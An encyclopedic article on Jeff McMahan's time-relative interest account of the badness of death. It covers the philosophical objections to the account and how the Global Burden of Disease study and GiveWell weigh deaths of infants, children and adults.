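# The time-relative interest account of the badness of death, and its use in comparing charities

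## What the account says and the case for it

The time-relative interest account (TRIA) is a theory in moral philosophy about how bad a death is for the one who dies. The philosopher Jeff McMahan set it out in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Under TRIA, a death is worse the more good life the victim loses and the stronger the psychological ties would have been between the victim at death and their later self. Health planners and charity evaluators have to compare deaths at different ages, and TRIA gives them a reason to count a baby's death as less bad than a young adult's, even though the baby loses more years.

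The puzzle behind the theory is that many people think a 25-year-old's death is worse than a newborn's, even though the newborn loses perhaps eighty years of life and the 25-year-old about fifty-five. They think it is worse for the 25-year-old, leaving aside the effects on parents, partners and workmates. Not everyone shares this judgement, and Solberg and Gamlund (2016) collect remarks on both sides in *The badness of death and priorities in health*. Some writers on health policy call death in childhood particularly tragic because children lose the most years, while the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought most people find an infant's death terrible, a three-year-old's worse, and an adolescent's worse still.

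### Death as lost life

The puzzle does not arise if the ancient philosopher Epicurus was right that once a person has died, nobody remains for whom the death could be bad. Epicureanism, the modern view named after him, is that death is not bad for the person who dies, whatever their age.

Most philosophers now reject this, and their usual reply doesn't require the victim to exist after death. McMahan's *Foreword* to the 2019 collection *Saving People from the Harm of Death* describes the reply as comparing the life a person has if she dies at a certain time with the life she would have had otherwise. If the longer life would have been better, the death was bad for her, and the difference between the two lives measures how bad it was. McMahan calls this the life comparative account. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, usually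 call it deprivationism.

The life comparative account gives sensible results for adults, since dying at 30 comes out worse than dying at 90. But the gap between the actual life and the longer life it is compared with is widest when the actual life is shortest, so the account implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. When one begins to exist depends on one's theory of personal identity. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, places it at the point where the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception, and finds it hard to accept that dying at 28 weeks is worse for a fetus than dying in the teenage years is for a teenager. On this account, anyone who thinks that we begin at conception has to say the same of an embryo. Solberg and Gamlund point out that few of the account's defenders think this. Most therefore avoid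 the most startling version of the result, but they still have to rank the deaths of late fetuses and newborns as the worst.

Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, retells a case from McMahan. A woman of 35 is due to give birth the next day, and complications mean that the doctor can save either her or the fetus. She would live another 35 years. The fetus has an incurable condition that would kill it at 35. Each would lose the same number of years, so the life comparative account implies that their deaths would be equally bad. McMahan thinks that people would save the woman, and not merely for the sake of those who depend on her. If he is right, something besides the amount of life lost affects how bad a death is.

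### What ties a person to a future

McMahan accepts that death is bad because of what it takes away, but he measures the loss differently, based on an argument about self-interest by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. People care about their own futures differently from how they care about their friends' futures. The obvious explanation is identity. A woman dreads tomorrow's toothache because she is the one who will have it.

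Parfit tested that explanation with a case called Division, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. One of three identical triplets has a fatally injured body and a healthy brain. His brothers have lost both cerebral hemispheres, but their bodies and brain stems still work. A surgeon separates the first man's hemispheres and puts one into each brother. People can survive the loss of a whole hemisphere, so if the surgeon had transplanted only one and destroyed the other, the man would have survived in the body that received it. With both transplanted, two different people wake up, each with his own mind. The man cannot be both of them, and Parfit concluded that he ceases to exist. Yet it would be odd for him to dread the operation as he would dread an ordinary death, because each survivor has the link to him that would have amounted to his own survival had the other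 transplant failed. The operation preserves most of what he wanted from going on living, even though neither survivor is him.

Parfit therefore argued that self-interested concern is rational because of the relations that normally accompany identity, not because of identity itself. In Division, those relations hold without identity. McMahan calls them the prudential unity relations and counts three. Psychological connections are direct links, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, between a desire and its later satisfaction, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief or character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. For example, a woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 10, but she remembers being 45, and at 45 she remembered being 10. Continuity of consciousness requires only that the same mind keep its capacity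 for consciousness, even during sleep, whatever happens to the mind's contents.

McMahan departs from Parfit on two points. For Parfit, two similar mental states could count as connected whatever caused the similarity, so a perfect replica, made at the moment the original body was painlessly destroyed, would be as good for a person as ordinary survival. McMahan requires both states to belong to the same functioning brain matter, and he would have no self-interested concern about the future if he were going to be replaced by a replica.

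McMahan's other departure is to add continuity of consciousness to Parfit's list, which he does because of the following example. Suppose that a person's brain stays conscious while some process erases all her memories, beliefs and desires, and that torture follows immediately. It seems rational for her to fear the torture beforehand, although no psychological connection or continuity will link her to the one who suffers it. McMahan thinks this relation alone supports much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits or about anything far off. Continuity of consciousness is nearly all that joins a newborn to its adult self, so if it could support strong concern about pleasures decades away, there would be no reason to discount the newborn's loss.

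Identity is all or nothing, but the prudential unity relations come in degrees. If identity were what mattered, it would be rational to care equally about every part of one's future, other things being equal. If the relations matter instead, it can be rational to care more about the times to which one has stronger ties. McMahan therefore uses the idea of a time-relative interest, whose strength depends on the size of the future good or harm and on the strength of the relations between the individual now and the same individual when that good or harm occurs. "Interest" here means a stake, so a baby can have one without wanting anything for its future.

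McMahan holds that weak psychological ties reduce a person's stake in a future life even if the person would survive to live it. McKerlie (2005), in a review essay also titled *The Ethics of Killing*, observes that Parfit had a ready explanation for this and McMahan does not. In Parfit's theory, identity consists in psychological relations, so it is natural that concern should fade as they do. In McMahan's theory, identity consists in the continued working of the parts of the brain that support consciousness, which is possible even when the psychological ties are very weak. McMahan supports his claim with an example he calls The Cure, in which a treatment would save a patient from a fatal disease but cause complete and permanent amnesia and a radical change of character. On McMahan's theory the patient would survive the treatment, since the same brain would go on supporting consciousness,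 so he should accept at once if survival were all that mattered. That people hesitate suggests that they see little in the later life for the patient as he is now. An essay in the Portuguese journal Forma de Vida (2022), which describes the side effects as a new temperament and new tastes, plans and convictions, agrees with McMahan that taking the treatment would be imprudent.

Like the patient, the newborn has a long and possibly happy life ahead but almost no psychological connection to it. McMahan wrote that the future an infant loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else". The parallel is imperfect because the patient, unlike the newborn, has a character and plans to lose, and grief for these may explain some of the reluctance to take the treatment. Readers who would take it without much hesitation have less reason to accept the discount.

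### The formula and a worked example

Ehlert writes the two accounts as short formulas. Let *b* be the badness of a death for its victim and *w* the well-being the victim loses. On the life comparative account, *b* = *w*. On TRIA,

*b* = *w* × *r*,

where *r* is the strength of the prudential unity relations that would have held between the victim at death and the same individual later. If *r* runs from 0 to 1, a value of 1 gives back the life comparative account, and a value of 0 means that the victim loses nothing that counts. The single *r* is a simplification. Ties normally weaken with time, so strictly every future good should have its own weight, and the badness of the death is the sum of the weighted goods. *r* is then a kind of average over the life that the victim would have had.

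Solberg and Gamlund put numbers in. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They assume that everyone whom medicine saves lives to 86. An infant's death then costs 86 DALYs and a 15-year-old's costs 71, so the life comparative account favours saving the infant. For TRIA they add a weight for what they call ownership of one's future, 0.5 for the infant and 1 for the 15-year-old:

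- infant: 86 × 0.5 = 43 weighted DALYs
- 15-year-old: 71 × 1 = 71 weighted DALYs

Weighting the infant's loss at 0.5 reverses the order. That number is an illustration, not based on any measurement of infant minds, and Solberg and Gamlund say the weights need more thought. The infant's weighted loss equals the 15-year-old's loss of 71 years at a weight of 71/86, or about 0.83. Any lower weight makes the 15-year-old's death worse, so 0.5 could be considerably too low without changing this comparison. Against a 25-year-old, who loses 61 years, the threshold is about 0.71.

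Comparisons with older adults depend more on the weight chosen. At 0.5, the infant's death is exactly as bad as the death of a 43-year-old, who also has 43 years to lose. McMahan's descriptions suggest a much lower weight, since he calls the infant almost completely cut off psychologically from its future self. A weight of 0.1 would leave 8.6 weighted DALYs, about what a 77-year-old loses. Both weights fit the theory as McMahan states it.

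### How the badness of death varies with age

On the life comparative account, death is worst at the very start of an individual's existence and becomes steadily less bad with age. TRIA instead implies that the badness of death is close to zero at first and rises as the mind develops, accelerating sharply soon after birth. It falls once the loss of remaining years outweighs any further mental growth. Gradualism is the name for views on which death becomes worse for its victim as they develop in early life.

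Philosophers disagree about the age at which death is worst. Solberg and Gamlund put it at around ten, when they judge ownership of the future to be complete. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, would put it earlier. A normally developing five-year-old understands past, present and future, has lasting memories, forms close friendships and can be afraid of death, and Millum thinks that five-year-olds already "have what it takes". He argues that asking for more is elitist about how sophisticated a person's projects must be before her future matters to her. McMahan is unsure whether there is a peak or a plateau, and grants that there is a case for placing the peak before adolescence. The disagreement makes no difference to a choice between a newborn and a 25-year-old, but it affects how to weigh the deaths of toddlers, because a numerical version of TRIA has to specify the age at which the discount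 ends.

The hump has support beyond Parfit's argument, since Millum shows that other theories of interests lead to much the same shape. Peter Singer ties the badness of killing to the preferences about the future that it thwarts, and small children have few of these. Joel Feinberg gave most importance to a person's larger aims, such as writing a book or raising a family, and infants have none. McMahan adds that an adult's death cuts short a life story already under way. But McKerlie weakens this last point by objecting that an infant's life has no story at all, and that it is hard to see why having none should be better than having one interrupted.

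### The argument from miscarriage

McMahan's best-known argument against the life comparative account starts from deaths that hardly anyone mourns as deaths. By his conservative estimate, two of every three human conceptions end in natural death before birth. Most people, he says, believe that we begin to exist at conception. If they also thought an embryo's death as serious a misfortune as an older child's, they would see miscarriage as a continuing disaster and demand action against it, and they do not. Elsewhere in the book he makes a related point about beings who would die within seconds of beginning to exist. Ben Bradley, a defender of the life comparative account, took that second passage as the main argument in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008), and reconstructed it in four premises:

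1. If the life comparative account is true, death at the earliest stage of life is extremely bad for its victim.
2. Never coming into existence is not bad for anyone.
3. If those two things hold, it is extremely important to stop someone from coming into existence who would die straight afterwards.
4. That is not extremely important.

It follows that the life comparative account is false. Bradley mainly disputes the third premise, that it is always important to prevent a great harm. In his counterexample, quoted in the blog post *Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013), a rescuer cures someone of a disease, giving him ten more happy years, after which he dies of something unrelated and misses another ten. The cure helped to bring about that later death, which was very bad for him. But he has no complaint against the rescuer, because without the cure he would have missed the second ten years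 anyway. Likewise, a being that never exists gets none of the life that an early death would have taken from it, so preventing its existence does not spare it that loss.

Millum concedes the point, and notes that McMahan makes it himself later in the book. He then repairs the argument by returning to miscarriage, where preventing existence is not the only option. Doctors can sometimes keep the pregnancy going, and research could enable them to do so more often. A fetus saved this way gets the whole life it would have lost. If the life comparative account were true, the reasons to fund such research would be at least as powerful as the reasons to fight diseases that kill children and adults. Spending suggests that few people believe this. The United States recorded 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, against 2,471,984 other deaths. The National Institutes of Health, the main public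 funder of medical research, received roughly $31 billion a year. About $1.3 billion of that went to its institute of child health, and only a small fraction of the institute's money paid for work on preventing miscarriage.

The repaired argument avoids Bradley's objection, but it establishes only a fact about people's attitudes. Low spending could have other causes. Many early miscarriages pass unnoticed, and if most of these embryos could not have lived long whatever anyone did, even the life comparative account would count their losses as small. A defender of that account can also deny that we exist so early, although late fetuses would still be a problem for it.

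Bradley also suggests that a fetus or infant may lose more than anyone else, but that the loss matters less morally because of the kind of being that suffers it. McKerlie independently raises the same possibility for infants. Millum thinks this is backwards, because people normally reason from how bad a harm is for someone to how much it matters. They also do not seem to regard a miscarriage as an immense harm that carries little weight. He adds that if moral status also grows gradually, the two explanations would have very similar practical results. The choice between them may therefore make little difference to a health planner.

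### Abortion and animals

If a fetus has almost no stake in its future, killing it painlessly does it almost no harm. McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, an undated draft, compares the death of an individual who has only just begun to exist to that individual's never having existed, and argues that even late abortion should be permissible if no one else is affected. This holds only if the fetus has no moral status, independent of its mind and well-being, that makes killing it wrong anyway. Opponents of abortion usually rely on such a status. Some base it on the fetus's potential to become a person, and McKerlie thinks that McMahan dismisses potential too quickly. He suggests that a nearly finished painting whose colours need three hours to set is already worth preserving for what it will become. Others ask why the same weak stake would not also excuse injuring a fetus.

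McMahan does not extend the argument to persons. Killing someone who has one day left to live, and would spend it in bed, frustrates very little interest but is still seriously wrong, because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. McMahan thinks very young infants fall below the level of mental development at which such respect applies. McKerlie reports that he accepts, against strong intuitions, that killing one is not seriously wrong when judged by the infant's own interests and moral claims. In *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, Fuller (2022) infers from the account that death is far worse for some animals than for some humans.

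## Objections about timing, injury before birth and consistent choice

### Injury before birth

If a fetus has almost no time-relative interest in its future, it also has almost no interest in avoiding a painless injury that will make decades of its later life worse. Few people who accept early abortion would accept that conclusion about injury. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan answered that anyone judging an act has to count its effects on all time-relative interests, including those that do not exist yet. An abortion frustrates one weak interest and stops any others from arising, but an injured fetus grows into an adult with strong interests, which the injury sets back for a lifetime.

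The philosopher Nils Holtug took this to mean that only interests that become actual at some time count. McMahan considers that view untenable. Which interests become actual depends on the choice itself, so the view cannot guide the choice and tends to justify whatever one does.

Even if later interests count, it is unclear how to add them up. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raised this question in a blog post, *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019). Suppose a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old die, and each loses twenty equally happy years. If every moment of a person's past contributes its own interest in avoiding the death, the 40-year-old has twice as many frustrated interests, so his death counts as much worse, which is implausible. How long he has existed also seems irrelevant. A man who came into existence a year ago, fully formed and apparently 39, would lose just as much by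 dying now, yet he has only one year of past interests to add.

Chappell proposes counting only the strongest interest that a person ever has in an event. Usually that is the interest held when the event happens, but for an injury before birth it is a later one. This stops the over-counting and fits McMahan's view of abortion, since a fetus that dies never acquires a stronger interest. But it assumes that the injured person would have had much the same interests without the injury.

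McMahan came to think that this is often false. In his example, a woman early in pregnancy ignores advice to take folic acid and has daily saunas, knowing that they raise the risk of spina bifida, a birth defect in which part of the spine protrudes through the back. Her daughter is born with a serious case. Had the woman followed the advice, the same child would have been born without it. The daughter needs special treatment from birth, which affects what she does, whom she meets and what she comes to value. As an adult she has a partner, children, friends and a vocation that she would not have had otherwise. Because most of what she cares about exists only in the life with spina bifida, that life almost certainly serves her actual interests better than the healthier one would have, and she may never have reason to regret the injury.

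McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. It resembles Parfit's non-identity problem, in which a woman who conceives too soon has a child with spina bifida instead of a different, healthier child a few months later. The actual child has no complaint, because he or she would otherwise never have existed.

The mother who skipped the folic acid still seems to have acted wrongly, but on McMahan's account she did not act against her daughter's interests on balance. His 2002 answer still works for injuries whose effects appear only in adulthood, because these upset plans and attachments the victim would have had anyway, but he needs a different one for early and extensive injuries. The life comparative account could explain the wrong in those cases, since it gives the fetus an enormous interest in having the best life possible, but McMahan rejects that account because of what it implies about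 early deaths.

McMahan concludes that injuring a fetus that will become a person is morally like creating a worse-off person in place of a better-off one. He compares two women. One injures her fetus for a minor benefit to herself, and the person it becomes has a lifetime well-being of 1,000 instead of 1,300. The other has two frozen embryos and can carry only one. For a similar benefit, she picks the embryo that will become a person with 1,000, when the other would have become a different person with 1,300. On McMahan's account, there is no significant moral difference between the two acts, though he concedes that most people think the injury more seriously wrong. He can still treat the injury as serious by judging the choice of embryo more harshly than common sense does. He can therefore condemn injury before birth only by relying on a contested claim in population ethics, the study of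 choices that affect who will exist. Anyone who thinks that the woman with the embryos did little wrong will have trouble explaining what was so bad about the injury.

### The doctor who must treat now

Millum sets out a problem about timing that the philosopher John Broome raised in *Weighing Lives* (2004). A doctor has two patients, a newborn and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one of them.

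Suppose that the adult is 25, that a full life lasts 80 years, and that the newborn's ties to its later self have a weight of 0.25, while the adult's have a weight of 1. Without treatment, the baby will die at 30 and lose 50 years, and the adult will die at 55 and lose 25. Weighted by their present ties, the baby's loss is 12.5 years and the adult's is 25, so the doctor should treat the adult. But in 30 years, when death is due, the baby will be a 30-year-old with full ties to the future who stands to lose 50 years, while the other patient stands to lose 25. If the doctor could reverse her decision then, she should, which Broome called incoherent.

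Millum replies that the relevant stake is the one the victim has at the time of death, however early the cause. The doctor should therefore treat the baby and will have no reason to change her mind later. He compares someone who plants a bomb in a kindergarten to go off tomorrow with someone who sets one to go off in six years. They are equally guilty of murder, even though the children the later bomb will kill do not exist yet.

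McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that the objection about the doctor had rested on a misreading. But McMahan denies that a person's interest in avoiding a given death is equally strong at all times, so a related conflict can still arise within a single life. An atheist of 30 might foresee that he will convert to Christianity at 90 and lose his faith by 95. At 90 he will need a painful treatment to survive. He might then reasonably refuse it, because he has little in common with the atheist he would become, yet at 30 he has reason to make sure that he cannot refuse. Broome thinks it cannot be right that a person ought at one time to prevent herself from doing what she ought to do at another.

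McMahan doubts that a change of religion would weaken the ties much, but he accepts the general result. He cites Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who expects his ideals to fade and therefore signs away estates he has yet to inherit. Many readers find this rational, and people do bind their later selves, so the conflict is tolerable in an account of self-interest. But a doctor choosing between patients needs a single answer, which Millum's rule provides.

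Broome also suggests that if interests vary with time, backward-looking interests should count, such as his strong interest as an adult in not having died as a baby. McMahan answers that such an interest can never be frustrated, because a baby who dies never comes to hold it. If it counted anyway, an interest in having been conceived would count too, and contraception would become objectionable.

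### Illness and death in the very young

Millum does not apply the time-of-death rule to illness. An illness sets people back at each time they live with it, so he adds up its effects over the whole life, with no discount for having started in infancy. This creates a puzzle. Suppose that doctors can save a newborn only by leaving her with a permanent disability that halves the value of each year. With a full life of 80 years and the same weight of 0.25:

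- death as a newborn: 80 × 0.25 = 20 DALYs
- a lifetime with the disability: 80 × 0.5 = 40 DALYs

The disability appears to be twice as bad as death, even though the life is worth living. The result doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. At a weight of 0.25, any lifelong disability that removes more than a quarter of each year's value counts as worse than death.

Millum's solution is to judge the death and the disability from the same point of view. If the choice determines whether the baby lives, her weak present ties to her future discount both. The disability then counts as 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 DALYs and death as 20, so the doctors should save her. McMahan had said something similar about a day-old infant whom a doctor can save, but who will then die at about 35. Dying at 35 will be worse for him than dying now would have been, but his only present interest is in living, and he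 will never have an interest that an early death would have served better.

The higher figure applies again when the choice is between different babies. In a case Millum calls Lives or Sight, an illness kills some newborns and blinds others. A blood test shows which babies will die and which will go blind, but the hospital doesn't have enough of the drug to cure them all. If blindness halves the value of a year, preventing a case of blindness averts 40 DALYs and preventing a death averts 20. Millum welcomes this result, since anyone who thinks some deaths are less bad than others should expect that treating an illness will sometimes do more good than saving a life. He adds that the babies who would die are plausibly worse off, which is a reason to put them first. Readers who are sure that the hospital should save lives first may instead take the case as evidence against such a steep discount.

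Suffering raises a similar difficulty. In an abstract in GHPriorities' workshop programme *Saving Lives From the Badness of Death* (2016), McMahan worried that his account could not explain why euthanasia is important for someone who will suffer greatly after a sharp psychological break. In his 2019 chapter on early death, he tries to answer this worry with a case called Suffering Later. A fetus will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. If they do, it will have a few weeks of mild pleasure, some neutral years, and then months of intense suffering before it dies. The fetus has almost no present stake in avoiding that suffering, yet McMahan believes the doctors ought not to treat it.

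McMahan therefore considers an Asymmetric Interest Account, on which future suffering counts in full however weak the individual's present ties to the future, while future benefits count only as far as the individual now has a stake in them. Happiness can still compensate for suffering in a normal life, even if it gives no reason to prolong that life, so the account does not imply that every fetus would be better off dead. But it has trouble with a companion case, Suffering Now, in which treating a fetus brings some weeks of moderate suffering, then neutral years, then many happy ones. McMahan suspects that most people would treat this fetus. He prefers a weaker version of the asymmetry, in which later benefits give some reason, though less than if the individual had a present stake in them.

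The asymmetry supports Millum's practice of counting illness in full, at least when the illness is painful. But the asymmetry doesn't follow from the prudential unity relations. McMahan borrows it from the common belief that there is reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one.

### Campbell's Three-Option Case

Tim Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, describes two newborns, Alex and Ben, who will both die of a disease unless doctors treat them. A clinic can receive only one of three medicines, with these results:

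| Medicine | Alex's age at death | Ben's age at death |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

All the years are healthy ones. Campbell compares the medicines in pairs, using a different principle for each pair:

- Saving Newborns from Death: save a newborn even if it will then die at 30. This favours Y over X, since Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing.
- Young Adults over Newborns: prevent a death in young adulthood before a newborn's death, even if the newborn would gain twice as many years. This favours Z over Y, since Alex's death at 30 costs him 40 years and Ben's death at birth costs him 80.
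- Weak Life Extension: give one newborn 80 years before giving another 70. This favours X over Z.

The result is a cycle in which Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z. Someone who started with X might pay a little to swap it for Y, pay again for Z, and pay once more to get X back. Campbell grants that planning ahead might prevent this. He still thinks Young Adults over Newborns, which TRIA supports, is the least plausible assumption and should be rejected.

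The cycle depends on the rule used to answer Broome. Both patients are newborns when the medicine arrives, so if only their present stakes counted, Ben's 80 years would outweigh Alex's 40. Y would then beat both X and Z, and there would be no cycle. Alex's loss outweighs Ben's only because under this rule its weight depends on the stake he will have at 30.

A defender of TRIA might accept the cycle and choose one medicine when all three are available. Campbell argues that any choice would violate Contraction Consistency, the principle that the right choice from a set of options remains right when some of the other options are removed. If Z is right, removing Y makes X right. If Y is right, removing X makes Z right. If X is right, removing Z makes Y right. To show how odd this is, he imagines someone who has only Y and Z to choose from and is fetching Z when X becomes available. If Y is the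 right choice from all three, that person must put Z back and take Y, even though X seems to have no bearing on which of the other two is better.

In *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, McMahan chooses Y when all three options are available but Z when only Y and Z are, and says that this change of mind is reasonable. Alex reaches 30 in both Y and Z, so choosing between them is like choosing between saving a man of 30 and creating Ben, and McMahan thinks that common sense favours saving the man. On his account, an individual who has only just begun to exist has no real stake in the future, so saving it is morally like creating a new person. The choice between X and Z is therefore like one between creating Ben and creating Alex, and the longer life is preferable. Y gives Alex thirty years that are a pure gain compared with X, but an early death compared with Z. McMahan isn't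 surprised that verdicts about the pairs don't form a single ranking.

Adding X to a choice between Y and Z means that Alex may never reach 30, which puts him in the same position as Ben. Y gives both of them a good life. Alex might complain that Z would have been better for him, but McMahan finds this complaint unreasonable, because without Y the right choice would have been X, which gives Alex nothing.

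McMahan's reply explains the cycle but does not remove it, and it requires him to give up both acyclicity and Contraction Consistency as universal principles. He also assumes that there is some moral reason to create happy people, which many philosophers deny. His verdict for Z over Y requires that reason to be less than half as strong as the reason to give the same benefit to someone who will exist anyway. Moreover, he argues mainly about individuals who have just begun to exist, while Campbell's patients are newborns, who have at least a slight interest in their futures. McMahan says that his arguments would work for infants too, but many people who would save the young adult before the newborn would not agree that saving a newborn is much like conceiving one.

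A health planner's ranking of two programmes could reverse because someone proposed a third that nobody would choose. Scoring each death by its badness and choosing the lowest total would avoid this, but it gives a worse answer. If a newborn's death has a weight of 0.25 and the longest life open to Alex is 70 years, the totals are 17.5 weighted years lost in X, 40 in Y and 20 in Z. The lowest total is X, in which Alex dies at birth, although Y would give him thirty years without making Ben worse off. McMahan rejects that choice as firmly as Campbell does.

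### Ranking outcomes instead of deaths

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to start from the badness of death at all. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome treats the harm death does and the goodness of a person's life as the same question. He has also argued that, on one reading, TRIA ranks lives in a circle. Suppose three possible lives have well-being of (1, −1, 4), (1, 1, 1) and (1) in successive periods. Their totals are 4, 3 and 1, so the first life is best and the last is worst. But someone at the end of the first period, with only weak ties to herself in the third period, might have more stake in avoiding the −1 than in reaching the 4. Dying then seems better for her than going on to live the life with the highest total. McMahan replies that these judgements do not conflict, because the last is about her interest at one time and the others are about how good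 whole lives are.

In *'Overlapping Consensus' on Deaths Early in Life*, a 2015 talk on health priorities, Hilary Greaves argues that planners need to compare whole outcomes. A complete cost-benefit analysis has to determine whether it is better that a person lives and dies at a given age or that she is never conceived. Weights for the badness of deaths don't settle this, and Greaves remarks that talk of badness can be unhelpful. The question belongs to population ethics, where there is little agreement, so she thinks it hopeless to defend TRIA as a shared foundation for health policy.

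Planners might still agree on how to weight deaths by age without agreeing on why, since Greaves shows that rival theories can be adapted to produce the familiar hump-shaped weighting. One of them, critical-level utilitarianism, holds that an extra life improves the outcome only if its lifetime well-being exceeds some threshold. If the threshold rises gradually from zero at conception to its full level at 30, the worst age to die can be about 15. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, can reach a similar result by counting the costs that children impose on others before they are old enough to work. In *The social disvalue of premature deaths* (2015), Greaves also argues for counting effects on others, saying that overpopulation makes it highly questionable to treat them as negligible.

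This objection has limited force against TRIA itself, because McMahan is describing which interests a death frustrates and does not claim to measure how much worse it makes the outcome. The objection is much stronger against a planner who uses TRIA's weights as a complete guide to spending. McMahan's reply to Campbell also already relies on claims about creating people. But Greaves has no agreed ranking of outcomes to offer instead. She doubts that the rival theories would produce the same curve, and suspects that common intuitions about the worst age to die may come partly from grief. She proposes averaging the curves, giving more weight to the theories that seem more likely to be true, but says it is a hard question what the result would be.

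## How global health bodies and GiveWell weigh deaths at different ages

Health funders have to weigh deaths at different ages whether or not they have a theory of what makes death bad. Malaria kills mostly young children and heart disease kills mostly older adults, so anyone who divides a budget between them has taken a view on how those deaths compare. Even counting every death as one is a choice, since it treats the deaths of a newborn and a 90-year-old as equally important. Counting lost years instead gives the newborn's death the most weight.

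### The Global Burden of Disease study

The best-known figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how many DALYs the world loses to each disease and injury. In the first version, which appeared in the 1990s, a year of life had a different value at different ages. The value of a year at age *x* was

0.1658 × *x* × *e*^(−0.04*x*).

The weight given to a year of life is zero at birth, peaks at about 1.5 at age 25, and stays above 1 between about 8 and 54. The researchers also discounted future years of life at 3% a year, much as economists discount future money.

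Together, age weighting and discounting produced a slight hump. According to Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, a newborn's death counted as about 33 DALYs, a death between 10 and 14 as about 37, and a death in the early twenties as about 34. The curve looks a little like TRIA's, but the calculation takes no account of the infant's mind. Age weights alone could never make a newborn's death count for less than a ten-year-old's, because the newborn loses every year that the ten-year-old loses and ten more. Discounting could, because the highly valued years of early adulthood are further away for a newborn. At 3%, the year lived at 25 keeps a little under half its value if death comes at birth, and almost two-thirds if it comes at ten.

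Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, justified the age weights by the dependence of the young and the old on the adults in between. The study's designers also cited surveys in which people valued a year of a young adult's life above a year of a small child's. These claims about social roles and public preferences differ from McMahan's reasons too, since someone could accept them and still think a baby has an enormous stake in its future.

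IHME, the University of Washington institute that leads the study, says that the 2010 edition dropped age weights and discounting after criticism and a consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. The World Health Organization (WHO) did the same soon afterwards. Mathers and Stevens explain that age weights had become hard to justify because researchers had come to see the DALY purely as a measure of lost health, not of the value of that health to society. In the 2010 edition, a newborn's death rose to 86 DALYs, compared with 64 for a death in the early twenties. WHO assumed a longer full lifespan and counted a newborn's death as 92 DALYs.

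In 2006, the economist Dean Jamison and colleagues had suggested an approach closer to TRIA, in which a fetus or infant acquires its "life potential" gradually, so that deaths around birth count for something but less than the full number of lost years. Murray and his colleagues replied that such considerations belong in decisions about priorities, not in the measure of health itself. A planner could still apply TRIA to DALYs afterwards, as Solberg and Gamlund do in their example of the infant and the 15-year-old.

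### Stillbirths

The study assigns no DALYs to a stillbirth. In *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life*, Dandona and Solberg (2023) point out that the death of a baby born alive at 24 weeks who dies at once counts as 86 DALYs, while the death of a baby in the womb at 40 weeks counts as none. They cite an estimate of nearly two million stillbirths from the 28th week of pregnancy onward in 2021.

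Neither of the main theories of death's badness supports a jump from 0 to 86 at birth. On the life comparative account, a fetus at 40 weeks loses about as much by dying as a newborn does. On TRIA, both have only a weak interest in continuing to live, and the 40-week fetus may have the stronger one because its brain is more developed.

Researchers report stillbirths as a separate statistic alongside DALYs, and *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)* warns that funders may take them less seriously as a result. It considers counting a stillbirth as a loss to the mother's health instead, but this gives very low numbers. It also tries to separate the subject from the abortion debate, since giving weight to fetal deaths may seem to imply something about abortion. TRIA would make that easier, because it could give a late stillbirth modest weight and an early fetal death almost none.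 Other statistics also leave out stillbirths. Leisher (2025), in *Stillbirths must be part of the conversation on newborn health*, puts them at 26% of deaths under five and says that most counts exclude them.

### GiveWell's staff weights

GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations direct large sums to global health, compares deaths with poverty as well as with each other. Its July 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives a rough example in which a $10,000 donation might double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. To compare such results, GiveWell gives each a moral weight, a number for how much good the outcome does. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a weight of 1.

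For several years GiveWell asked all its staff for their own weights, calculated each charity's cost-effectiveness under each set, and used the median result. By early 2019 this had produced weights of 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) lists some of the factors staff considered: life expectancy, the grief that deaths at different ages cause, people's economic contributions, and how far someone's personhood has developed.

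The last of these is close to TRIA, and the belief that GiveWell uses the account dates from this period. In GiveWell's 2016 spreadsheet, staff valued preventing the death of a child under five at 3 to 26 DALYs, with a median of 8.25. The previous year's calculation had used about 36. Figures as low as those in 2016 are hard to reach by counting lost years, even with time discounting. But a staff member could also have reached a low figure by giving more weight to the families who depend on adults.

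### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell's staff knew little about the lives of the people the charities affected, and the weights could change when staff joined or left. According to *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, by the research and advisory organisation IDinsight, GiveWell decided in 2017 to seek the views of the people its programmes serve. It then paid IDinsight to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya between May and September 2019.

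One set of questions concerned an imaginary disease with a risk of death of 20 in 1,000 over ten years. Interviewers asked how much people would pay for a vaccine that cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Dividing by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives about $41,000 and $34,000 per life. Another set asked people to choose between programmes for their community. One might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the other saved five children and gave the money to ten families. IDinsight converted both sets of answers into moral weights:

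| Source of the weights | Death under five | Death at five or older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Paying to reduce risk | 143 | 118 |
| Choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

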